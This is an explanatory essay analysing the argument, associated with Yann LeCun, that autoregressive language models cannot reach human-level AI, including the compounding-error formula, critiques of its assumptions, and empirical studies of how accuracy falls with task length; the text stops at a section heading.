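# The argument that autoregressive language models are a dead end for human-level AI

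## What the argument says and what it is about

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Some AI researchers argue that no system of this kind will reach human-level intelligence, however much text and computing power its developers give it. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He spent twelve years at Meta and left in November 2025 to start AMI Labs, which builds a different kind of system. His objection is to the method, and in slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) wrote that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. Other critics reach similar conclusions about language models for different reasons.

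### How the models learn and write

A program first cuts a sentence such as "The kettle is on the stove." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, this sentence has seven. During training, the network takes in "The" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does the same for "The kettle", "The kettle is", and so on. In practice, it processes all the positions at once, with a mask that stops each position from using tokens to its right. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. This penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The training procedure adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

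To write, the same network runs without a right answer to compare against. Given "The kettle is on the", it might put 0.6 on "stove", 0.2 on "table", 0.1 on "counter" and scatter the rest (these figures are invented). The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. This feeding back of the output is what "autoregressive" means. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

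P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The equation is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over sequences, so generating text from left to right does not by itself rule out any text. If there is a limit on what these models can do, it must come from what the network learned, how much it can compute before each token, or what it can take into account.

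The model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a conversation does not change them. The model also works within a context window, a limited stretch of tokens. It cannot use text outside the window unless another program has stored that text and puts it back.

### LeCun's case, premise by premise

The fullest spoken version dates from March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The most compact written one is a set of slides for a seminar at New York University in September 2025, where LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, added technical objections to the list of missing abilities. Put together, they give an argument of roughly this shape:

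1. Human-level intelligence requires at least four abilities: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning, and planning.
2. Autoregressive language models have none of the four, or have them only "in a very primitive way".
3. Text carries too little information for a network to learn from it how the world works. People get most of their knowledge by watching the world and acting in it.
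4. Each token brings some chance of taking the answer out of the set of correct answers, and this risk accumulates as the answer gets longer.
5. The network has a fixed number of layers, and so does a fixed amount of work per token, whereas reasoning and planning require a search for an output that meets an objective.
6. Predicting raw input piece by piece works for discrete material, such as text or DNA, and fails for continuous material, such as video. Developers therefore cannot make up for the poverty of text by giving the same kind of model pictures.
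7. More data and bigger networks will not cure these faults.

Conclusion: autoregressive language models will not reach human-level intelligence.

LeCun does not number his premises, and he more often assumes the seventh than states it, though he comes close in the slides, where he wrote that the error problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The argument depends heavily on this premise. Premises 1 and 2 alone support a conclusion only about the models of the day, which in March 2024 meant GPT-4 and Llama 2. To get from "these models cannot plan" to "no model of this kind ever will", LeCun needs the reasons in premises 3 to 6. Those reasons are independent of one another, so a critic could reject the error calculation entirely and still think text is too limited a source of training data.

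The premises also have different targets. Premise 3 is about training data, premise 4 about output, premise 5 about computation, and premise 6 about what the network is trained to predict. If a network learned from video as well as text, premise 3 would no longer apply to it, but premise 4 still would. The term "autoregressive language model" therefore covers several properties, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from using evidence about one of them to refute a claim about another.

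Premise 6 is the least familiar and, by 2026, the one LeCun relies on most. A computer can easily list a probability for each token in a vocabulary of 100,000. But a video frame of only 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, which is too many to list. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. One can predict that a wall will come into view, and perhaps a light, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, so a network that must predict those details has to model noise.

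But there are also far too many possible pages of text to list, and language models can still generate a page one token at a time, so the size of the number does not settle the matter. Developers can do the same with pictures by cutting them into patches, and LeCun's own slide includes image patches and speech segments among the things a token may represent. The premise must then be that this kind of training teaches a network little about the world, which is an empirical claim. LeCun's evidence in 2024 was that his group at Meta had tried for about ten years to learn from video by predicting it, and he called the result "a complete failure".

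### Three readings of "dead end"

The conclusion that autoregressive language models are a dead end is ambiguous. On the scaling reading, the mildest, bigger models trained on text alone will not be enough for human-level AI. On the component reading, language models will survive as one part of a larger system in which other parts do the thinking. On the abandonment reading, researchers who want human-level AI should drop the architecture.

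LeCun has defended all three readings, most often the scaling one. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). In October 2025 The Financial News (2025) reported him telling a symposium in Seoul that text alone could not produce it. This is a fairly safe position, and it leaves open whether models could get there by also learning from images, or from trial and error on tasks that a program can check. LeCun had already called the image-reading models "basically hacks" in 2024.

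The component reading appears early, in *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), one attendee's notes on a talk that May. According to the notes, which may leave out qualifications, the problem lay in the word "auto-regressive", and a planner on top of the model, or a chain of thought, could solve it. LeCun expressed the same idea in June 2026 in *AI for the Real World*, when he told Gamble, an investor in his company, that "language will serve as an interface to a system that thinks". By then he had a lower opinion of chain of thought, which he called a very inefficient way of coercing a token predictor into something like reasoning.

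The September 2025 slides are the best source for the abandonment reading. In them LeCun wrote "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", and his recommendations included "Abandon generative models" and, in capitals, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs". French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 at RAISE, a technology conference in Paris, "The very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world."

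The dates don't show that the position hardened or softened over the years, since the June 2026 interview alone contains both the scaling and the component reading. The charitable interpretation is that the strong language is advice to researchers who can choose their problems freely to leave language models to the companies that already invest heavily in them. That advice can be sound even if the models end up as part of the eventual system, but it doesn't imply that the architecture can't reach human-level AI.

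LeCun accepts step-by-step prediction, and the design on his slides uses it. In that design, a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action, then uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. He objects to predicting every detail and to output that no search has tested against a goal. His alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of the future that leaves out fine detail.

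The term "language model" is also ambiguous. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, discusses systems in which a model writes many candidate answers and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun describes these as "no longer pure LLMs" because a pure LLM does no search. The distinction is fair, but if every addition that works turns the system into something other than a language model, no result could count against the thesis. A model that writes a long chain of thought before its answer is still autoregressive in the strict sense, because it predicts a token, adds it to the input and repeats. Adding a separate rater changes the system around the model but not how the model generates text.

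### The claim from 2022 to late 2026

The argument grew out of a proposal for a different kind of system. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun published a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which outlines a machine made of modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts where an imagined action would lead, a cost module rates the outcome, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The machine also has a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Given this history, the four abilities in premise 1 look more like a specification of that machine than a neutral definition of intelligence. The list may still be right, but it is fair to ask whether a system could have the abilities without the modules.

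The point about continuous data is nearly as old as the proposal. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a January lecture at the University of Washington, already states that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". LeCun's claim about reasoning has since narrowed. In March 2024 he said that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan", and made no exception for any subject. In his September 2025 slides he mentioned AI systems that "do math problems, prove theorems" and asked where the domestic robot was. By June 2026 he accepted that language models work well in coding and mathematics, which he explained by saying that reasoning in those two fields is itself done by manipulating symbols. He told Gamble that for everyday common sense and planning they are "just never going to get there".

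LeCun's emphasis shifts in the same way in his conversation with Manyika from early 2026. He lists three limitations and leaves out compounding errors, which had their own slide a few months before. The first limitation is that nobody can predict everything in sensor data, so a system must find a representation that leaves out the unpredictable part. The second is that language models lack a world model with which to plan. The third is that experts who supply example answers in training can never cover the long tail of odd questions, where a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

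Back in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that next-word prediction excels at tasks with predictable sequences, such as programming and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, relaying the Korea Herald). This is a significant concession, because one bad step can ruin a long proof or program. Success at these tasks is therefore evidence against premises 4 and 5 as general laws about these models, though it does not affect premises 3 and 6.

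LeCun now has a financial stake in the outcome. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that his startup, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. That is a reason to read his 2026 interviews with some care, but hardly to dismiss his view, which he held for years while his employer was building the Llama language models.

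In March 2023 LeCun predicted that in five years nobody sensible would be using autoregressive models. Two months later, according to the notes from Northeastern, he made much the same forecast, saying that ChatGPT and similar systems would fade into obscurity within five years and other architectures would replace them. In an April 2025 Newsweek interview, reproduced in *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), he predicted that language models would be "largely obsolete within five years" and qualified his hopes for a successor with "if we can make this work within three to five years". He repeated the five-year figure in Seoul that October, and again to Bloomberg in June 2026.

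The forecasts kept a five-year horizon for more than three years, so the predicted date moved from March 2028 to the middle of 2031. The wording also weakened, from nobody sensible using the models to the models being largely obsolete. None of these forecasts has failed yet; in December 2026 the earliest still had about fifteen months to run. LeCun gave a more cautious estimate of his own side's progress in April 2026. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human intelligence, without having reached it. The two predictions are compatible, since something better could displace language models long before anything is human-level. But obsolescence is a poor test of the argument, because a cheaper rival can displace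 an architecture whose abilities have no limit, while a very limited architecture can keep selling for decades.

### What "human-level" can mean

LeCun told Manyika that human-level AI covers systems with "all the capabilities of humans, perhaps better in some domains". He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because human intelligence is itself specialised, shaped by what our species needed to survive. Other people in the debate often mean something narrower, and at least three standards are in use.

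One standard for human-level AI is written work, meaning whatever a person can do by reading and writing text, such as examinations, programs, proofs and legal memoranda. Premise 6 hardly matters by this standard because text is already discrete, and LeCun concedes much of this work to language models in his remarks on code and mathematics. The open questions are whether the models can stay reliable over long tasks, plan, and do the work without lasting memory.

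A broader standard is the ability to do all paid work, including that of programmers and lawyers but also nurses, electricians and chemical plant operators. Gamble, summing up the case for AMI, writes that most of the economy runs on physical systems, with text as a wrapper around the work. She gives no figures, and the boundary between physical and text-based work is blurry because many people run physical systems from a keyboard. Anyone applying this standard would probably have to judge each occupation separately.

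The third standard is physical competence, the source of LeCun's favourite examples. A ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher, a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours, and a house cat plans complicated movements, yet no company sells a robot that can do those chores or a car that can drive itself everywhere. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines. By this standard, the argument rests almost entirely on premises 3 and 6, and language models can't refute those premises by proving theorems. The lack of a domestic robot is also no evidence that language models can't master written work.

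The driving example adds another measure, since it concerns how fast the teenager learns as well as how well the teenager drives. A car that drove perfectly after millions of hours of practice would match human competence but still fall short of what LeCun told Gamble is the true property of intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without training for them. A list of tasks that models have mastered, however long, will not persuade someone who uses "human-level" in this sense unless it also shows how much training each task took.

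## The compounding-error formula and its assumptions

LeCun has put premise 4, that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer, in the form of a short calculation. The picture behind it is a tree. The prompt is the root, each token the model could write next is a branch, and every branch splits again for the token after that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are already ten billion paths two tokens long. Somewhere in this tree is a much smaller subtree of correct answers. The model starts inside it, and at each step there is some probability e that the new token leads out. The model stays inside for one step with probability 1 − e, for two steps with probability (1 − e)², and for n steps with probability

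P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. The chance of a correct answer halves roughly every ln 2 / e tokens, which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 693 tokens, about a page of text, when e is 0.1%.

Accounts of the formula's origin differ. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits LeCun's 2022 position paper but quotes no passage from it. The earliest firmly dated statement is from March 2023, when LeCun posted a Twitter thread along with the slides he had used to open a debate at New York University. NYU's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023) dates the debate to 24 March. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the thread. In it, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't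 eliminate the problem, and he said the same of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. He thought a real solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

### What the formula takes for granted

The algebra is fine. Miranda lists three assumptions that it depends on:

1. The error rate e is the same at every position.
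2. Errors at different positions are independent.
3. No error can be repaired.

LeCun is open about independence. His September 2025 slide states it next to the formula, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he called it "a very strong assumption". But independence matters less than one might expect. Let eₜ be the probability that token t takes the answer out of the correct set, given that the answer was still inside it. Then

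P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, whether or not the errors are independent. If every eₜ stays above some fixed positive number, the product shrinks exponentially, just as LeCun says. If the risk falls fast enough as the answer goes on, it doesn't. Suppose eₜ is 0.01/t², so that the first token carries a risk of 1%, the second 0.25%, and so on. All the risks together then come to less than 1.7%, and even an endless answer would stay correct with a probability above 98%. Nobody has shown that real models behave like this, but the example shows that the formula needs a floor under the risk per token.

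The word "correct" is harder to define. Asked where the kettle is, a model can write "On the stove", "It's on the hob" or "You left it on the cooker", so a token that departs from the most likely wording is not necessarily an error. Even if the subtree includes all good wordings, its boundary has two possible definitions. A strict definition includes any text that contains nothing false, while an open definition includes any text that some continuation could still turn into a good answer.

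Under the open definition, an error can't be repaired, because if no continuation of a text is good, adding another token can't create one. But e is then tiny for most tasks, since a model that has written something false can nearly always add "That was wrong" and continue. If it doesn't, the error becomes irreparable only when the model stops writing. Under the strict definition, e is as large as the rate at which the model makes mistakes, but a mistake doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong. The argument is alarming only if one combines the high error rate of the strict definition with the irreparable errors of the open one.

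A related confusion is between wrong text and unlikely text. In the comments on *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a 2023 forum post, a participant called Razied defended LeCun without using the formula. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's distribution. Razied argued that the probability under p of a typical text written by the model, compared with that of a typical human text, falls like exp(−τn), where

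τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

Here D measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, and H is the average unpredictability per token. The longer the model writes, the further it gets from anything in its training data.

The post's author replied that we want text that makes sense, even if a person probably wouldn't have written it. This seems right, since any particular long letter, even a good one, is extremely improbable. τ also doesn't have to be positive, although Razied assumed it was. A model that always picks the most likely token has an H(q) of zero and can produce text that is more probable than typical human writing, though often duller. Razied's worry about unfamiliar inputs is still valid, but it is about how well the network generalises, which the exponential doesn't determine.

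### When a slip can be repaired

Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a chain of two states, on track and off track, in which the model can move in either direction. Let r be the probability that a model which is off track gets back on at the next step. If aₜ is the probability of being on track after t steps, then

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − e) + (1 − aₜ)r

In the long run the two flows balance, and the probability of being on track settles at r / (r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 that is 0.1 / 0.11, or about 91%. (The figures are only for illustration.) The results at different lengths, always with a 1% error rate, are:

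| Steps | No repair | 1% chance of repair per step | 10% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% |

Even with a low rate of repair, the curve levels off above zero. The probability that the model has never made an error is still 0.004% after 1,000 steps, but that isn't the relevant probability.

In the same forum debate, the pseudonymous writer Gwern thought this settled the matter: "LeCun is trivially wrong. Proof: 'inner monologue works'." A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls. This refutes the claim that error can only grow with length, but it doesn't tell us how large r is, and r may be small for a model trained only to imitate. In Razied's example, a model writing chess commentary reports that the queen was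 captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model continues as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make even less sense. Whether models recover in practice is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may change if a verifier, such as a proof checker, rejects bad steps as they come.

In some tasks, a single error is enough to cause failure. A payment to the wrong account, the deletion of a file with no backup and a move in a chess match take effect at once, and later tokens cannot undo them. A long serial number or a formal proof must also be correct in every part, but the model can often revise a draft, so an error causes failure only if it remains in the final version. The model is also unlikely to correct an error that comes from lacking a fact it cannot look up, because nothing available to it indicates the mistake.

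### A few hard tokens and many easy ones

The formula also treats all tokens alike. In "The treaty was signed in 1648", almost any competent model will get "was" and "in" right, and nearly all the risk is in the date. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a model on this difference. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, and n − k others, and give each group its own error rate:

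P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non to approach zero as the context builds up, so k determines the outcome. They describe three cases. If k grows like the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k grows like the square root of n, the chance follows a "stretched exponential", which falls at a rate between the two. If k stops growing once the answer has made its main commitments, reliability stops falling too. For an answer of 10,000 tokens with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, square-root growth gives 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of success. LeCun's formula, with a 1% error rate on every token, gives a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

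The weak point is the assumption that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by Fang and others that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. But if 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the success rate still decays exponentially, only more slowly. In the example, there would be 900 key tokens and a success rate of about 0.01%. They support their hypothesis of slower growth by saying that even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. That may be true of an argument with one thesis, but it is less plausible for a list of separate facts, such as a telephone directory. Dependence on distant context is also an imperfect sign of importance, since a wrong digit in a sum can make the answer wrong even when the line above contains everything needed to get it right.

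The treatment of the easy tokens also has a gap, because e_non must approach zero quickly enough. If the risk at position t fell only as 1/t, the product would still go to zero, though as a power of n rather than exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model "a synthesis, not a derivation". Nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the three regimes are not curves fitted to data. The model is a good reason to distrust the simple exponential, but it doesn't establish which curve should replace it.

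### What imitation learning adds

Robotics researchers encountered the problem long before language models worked well. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, it learns to predict the expert's next action in each situation. Training a network on human text is a form of behaviour cloning, with writers as the experts and tokens as the actions. The recordings cover only situations that the expert got into. If a program trained this way to drive drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that no recording contains.

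The classic analysis is by Ross and Bagnell (2010). Suppose the program errs with probability e per step in familiar situations, and that in the worst case every step after an error is bad. Over n steps the chance of an error is roughly en, and one error can spoil up to n steps, so the expected number of bad steps can grow like en². Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount this result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* and note that a world with only three states can produce the worst case.

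A later method called DAgger reduces this growth by having the expert label the situations the program reaches on its own with the correct action. If the task is also recoverable, meaning that one wrong action adds little to the loss once the expert takes over, the loss grows in proportion to n instead of n². In the 2023 debate, Razied concluded from this work that a language model would need a collection of its own mistakes with human corrections, many times the size of the internet, and that no one was likely to write it.

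Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is not inevitable even without such corrections. They study behaviour cloning with the −log p penalty, the one used to train language models. They assume that the program uses the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that some setting of those weights would reproduce the expert exactly. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a task that receives a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, the program's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

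8 ln(2|Π| / δ) / m

where m is the number of recordings and |Π| the number of different programs the learner could have chosen. The length n does not appear. In terms of LeCun's formula, e is not a constant here: the risks of a first slip, added up over the whole task, stay below a total that doesn't depend on length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. A simplified test on language generation gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

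The theorem assumes recordings as long as the task, so it does not cover a model trained on short texts and asked for a long one. It also assumes a deterministic expert, but human writers are not deterministic, since many continuations are acceptable. For nondeterministic experts, the bound still does not depend on n if the whole output gets a single final score, though the shortfall shrinks more slowly as recordings are added. If each step is scored separately, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length, and no imitation method avoids this in the worst case.

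The assumption that some setting of the weights matches the expert exactly is even harder to accept, because the expert here is everyone who has written text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that the error can again grow with length. It measures the gap between two distributions over whole texts by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two are identical. If the best available model has a gap of d from the expert, next-token training on texts of n tokens may choose a model whose gap is about d × n, up to a maximum, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

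A known statistical estimator keeps the gap within a constant multiple of d at any length, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. No objective that adds up a loss token by token can avoid a factor proportional to n in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, extra computation can reduce the factor from n to about n/K for any fixed K.

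This is the best theoretical support for LeCun's worry, though only partial support. It confirms that an imperfect imitator can get worse with length for reasons that more data won't fix. But the growth is proportional to length, not exponential, and it comes from how training selects a model rather than from writing left to right. The better model that the impractical estimator would find could also write one token at a time, so LeCun's 2023 proposal to make the models non-autoregressive doesn't follow. The barrier also applies only to objectives that sum a loss over tokens, so it doesn't cover training that rewards a whole answer for being right.

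### No fixed ceiling, and the long tail

Even if the formula were exactly right, it wouldn't set a maximum length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is about ln 2 / e, so halving e doubles it. At an error rate of one in a million, it would be about 690,000 tokens. For 99% reliability, the length is about 0.01 / e, or 10,000 tokens at the same error rate, and it also doubles when e halves. Razied thought this too small a gain for the effort, because halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat and would "merely" double the coherent length. Whether it is too small depends on how hard it is to halve e, which the formula doesn't include. People make mistakes too, and the same kind of formula would apply to a person who could never correct them. To conclude from the formula that autoregressive models are a dead end, LeCun needs a reason why e can't fall far enough.

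LeCun offered one in 2024, when Fridman asked whether the amount of truth in the training data might pull the model toward true answers. He said no, citing the "curse of dimensionality": there are so many possible prompts that any training set covers only a tiny share of them. He said developers can fine-tune a model to do well on the questions people commonly ask, perhaps 80% of the total, but it will produce nonsense on the long tail of other prompts, which he brought up again with Manyika. According to LeCun, one can give a model an unfamiliar prompt by adding a random-looking string of characters, or by replacing a few words of an English question with the same words in another language.

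This is a serious argument, but it is a different one and fits badly with the formula. Suppose that 80% of prompts are familiar and carry no risk, while the other 20% carry a 5% risk of error per token. The average error rate is then 1% per token. LeCun's formula would give a success rate of 37% at 100 tokens and almost zero at 1,000. The actual rate would be about 80% at both lengths, because the familiar prompts never fail and nearly all the others have failed by token 100. A long tail of unusual prompts therefore makes the success rate level off, and the length of the answer has little to do with it, since a model can get an unusual question wrong in one word.

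A new prompt also doesn't necessarily make a model fail. Almost every prompt of more than a few sentences is new, and a model that failed on all of them would be useless. LeCun counts prompts "similar" to the training data as safe, so his argument depends on how different a prompt can be from that data before the model fails. This is a question about generalisation, and it arises for any system that learns from a limited set of examples, including one that plans its whole answer before writing.

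## How accuracy falls with length in practice

Under LeCun's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%, then 66%, then 43%. Several groups have measured how accuracy changes with length, and few of their results follow this curve closely. On some tasks accuracy drops much more abruptly than the formula predicts, and on others it drops less.

### GPT-2 to GPT-4

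In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) looked for the quadratic growth in error that imitation-learning theory allows. They gave a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the human writer, and they measured the error at each token as the gap between the two models' probabilities. The total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length.

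When GPT-2 always picked the most likely token, it accumulated 61% more error than its error rate on human-written text would predict, and it tended to repeat itself. When it picked more randomly, the excess was 25%. The weights were the same both times, so the excess depends partly on how the program chooses tokens. The error was measured by how probable the text was under a second model, so a true sentence counts as an error if that model assigns it a low probability.

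*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun cites, tested models on tasks with definite answers: multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy was 4%, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. When they checked each step of the written working, they usually found more propagated errors (correct operations on a wrong earlier number) than new mistakes.

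Dziri and colleagues also proved a limit for tasks that apply one function repeatedly. If e is the error rate and c is the highest chance of getting from a wrong intermediate value back to the right one, the success rate approaches at most c / (c + e) as the number of steps grows. This is the long-run level of Miranda's two-state chain, with c in place of r. The result is pessimistic only because they take c to be close to zero, reasoning that a wrong number leads to the right answer only by accident. That assumption is reasonable for a model that carries on from its mistake, but not for one that goes back and redoes the line.

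### Repetitive tasks with one right answer

The models of 2025 are much better at such tasks, but they still fail when the task is long enough. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on repeating one simple operation N times without tools. The tasks included replacing each letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are 2 × 2 matrices from quantum mechanics with a short multiplication table. The models usually got 100 problems at each length, and an answer counted only if every symbol was right.

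Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then collapsed. The length at which a model succeeded half the time ranged from 7 to 344 steps over the 19 combinations of model and task. A constant, independent error rate fitted none of the 19 curves. Hou and colleagues describe them with

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate per step and α is the error-accumulation factor. Each step added to the task multiplies the error rate of every step by α. If α is 1, the formula reduces to LeCun's. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a number close to 1 can become large when raised to a high power. With β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.03 (figures chosen for illustration), the chance of success is 90% at 50 steps, 39% at 100 and 0.2% at 150. With α = 1, it would still be 93% at 150 steps.

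The exact formula isn't well established, since three other curves with a sharp drop fit about as well, and one of them fits best in 14 of the 19 cases. There is better evidence that the error rate depends on how much the model does in one go. If the rate were constant, splitting a task in half wouldn't help, because the chance that both halves succeed would equal the chance of completing the whole task at once. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the Pauli strings in two pieces, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136. Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the outputs were far too short to fill a context window, even though each reply contained ten problems and was therefore longer than N suggests.

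Errors can multiply when a model sees its own mistakes and makes more of them as a result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a running sum. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

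Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even though the researchers scored only whether it added the new number correctly to its previous total. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. Razied used the chess commentary in the 2023 forum debate to describe the same problem, that a model trained to continue text follows bad text with more bad text.

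The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training rewards success rather than a likely continuation, or that the models don't refer back to their earlier answers.

Self-conditioning can't by itself explain the sharp drop in accuracy that Hou and colleagues found. Their score counts an answer as a failure after one wrong symbol, so further mistakes can't lower it. The risk of the first mistake must therefore rise with length. Sinha and colleagues found some of this too, since most models got worse over 100 turns even when the history contained no mistakes.

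The same researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested managed more than six. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's chance of error were the same at every step, its result would imply one uncorrected error in about 10,000 steps.

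### A proof that assumes no repair

In July 2026 the exponential returned in a more general form. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, separates two limits that are easy to confuse. The reliability ceiling belongs to the task:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. When the task is to add numbers, the prompt removes all of it, so R* is 1. For a wedding toast, R* is lower because the prompt leaves out facts about the couple, which the user could add, and the guests' taste, which perhaps no one could specify. This ceiling applies to any system that sees only the prompt, so it isn't an argument against autoregressive models in particular.

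The other limit concerns sequence fidelity, F, the probability that the model's output ends up within some tolerance of the desired one. Majumdar shows that if every step has at least a probability ε of going beyond the tolerance, then for an output of L tokens

F ≤ γ(L) × exp(−εL)

where γ(L) is at most 1 and gets smaller as earlier errors make later ones more likely. The proof needs a distance between texts that never shrinks as they get longer. In other words, later tokens never undo an error.

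The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on this assumption and the floor under ε. Under this assumption, a model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it still counts as wrong. Counting only irreparable errors avoids this problem, and Majumdar suggests something similar for ordinary prose, but ε may then be tiny. The theorem applies to tasks that meet its conditions, such as copying a long number with no chance to revise, but it doesn't establish how many tasks meet them.

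It doesn't explain the cliff either. An earlier version from June, Majumdar (2026), *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, said that drift makes reliability fall faster than exponentially. The July version withdraws that claim and notes that no bound of its kind can fall that fast.

### From tokens to hours of work

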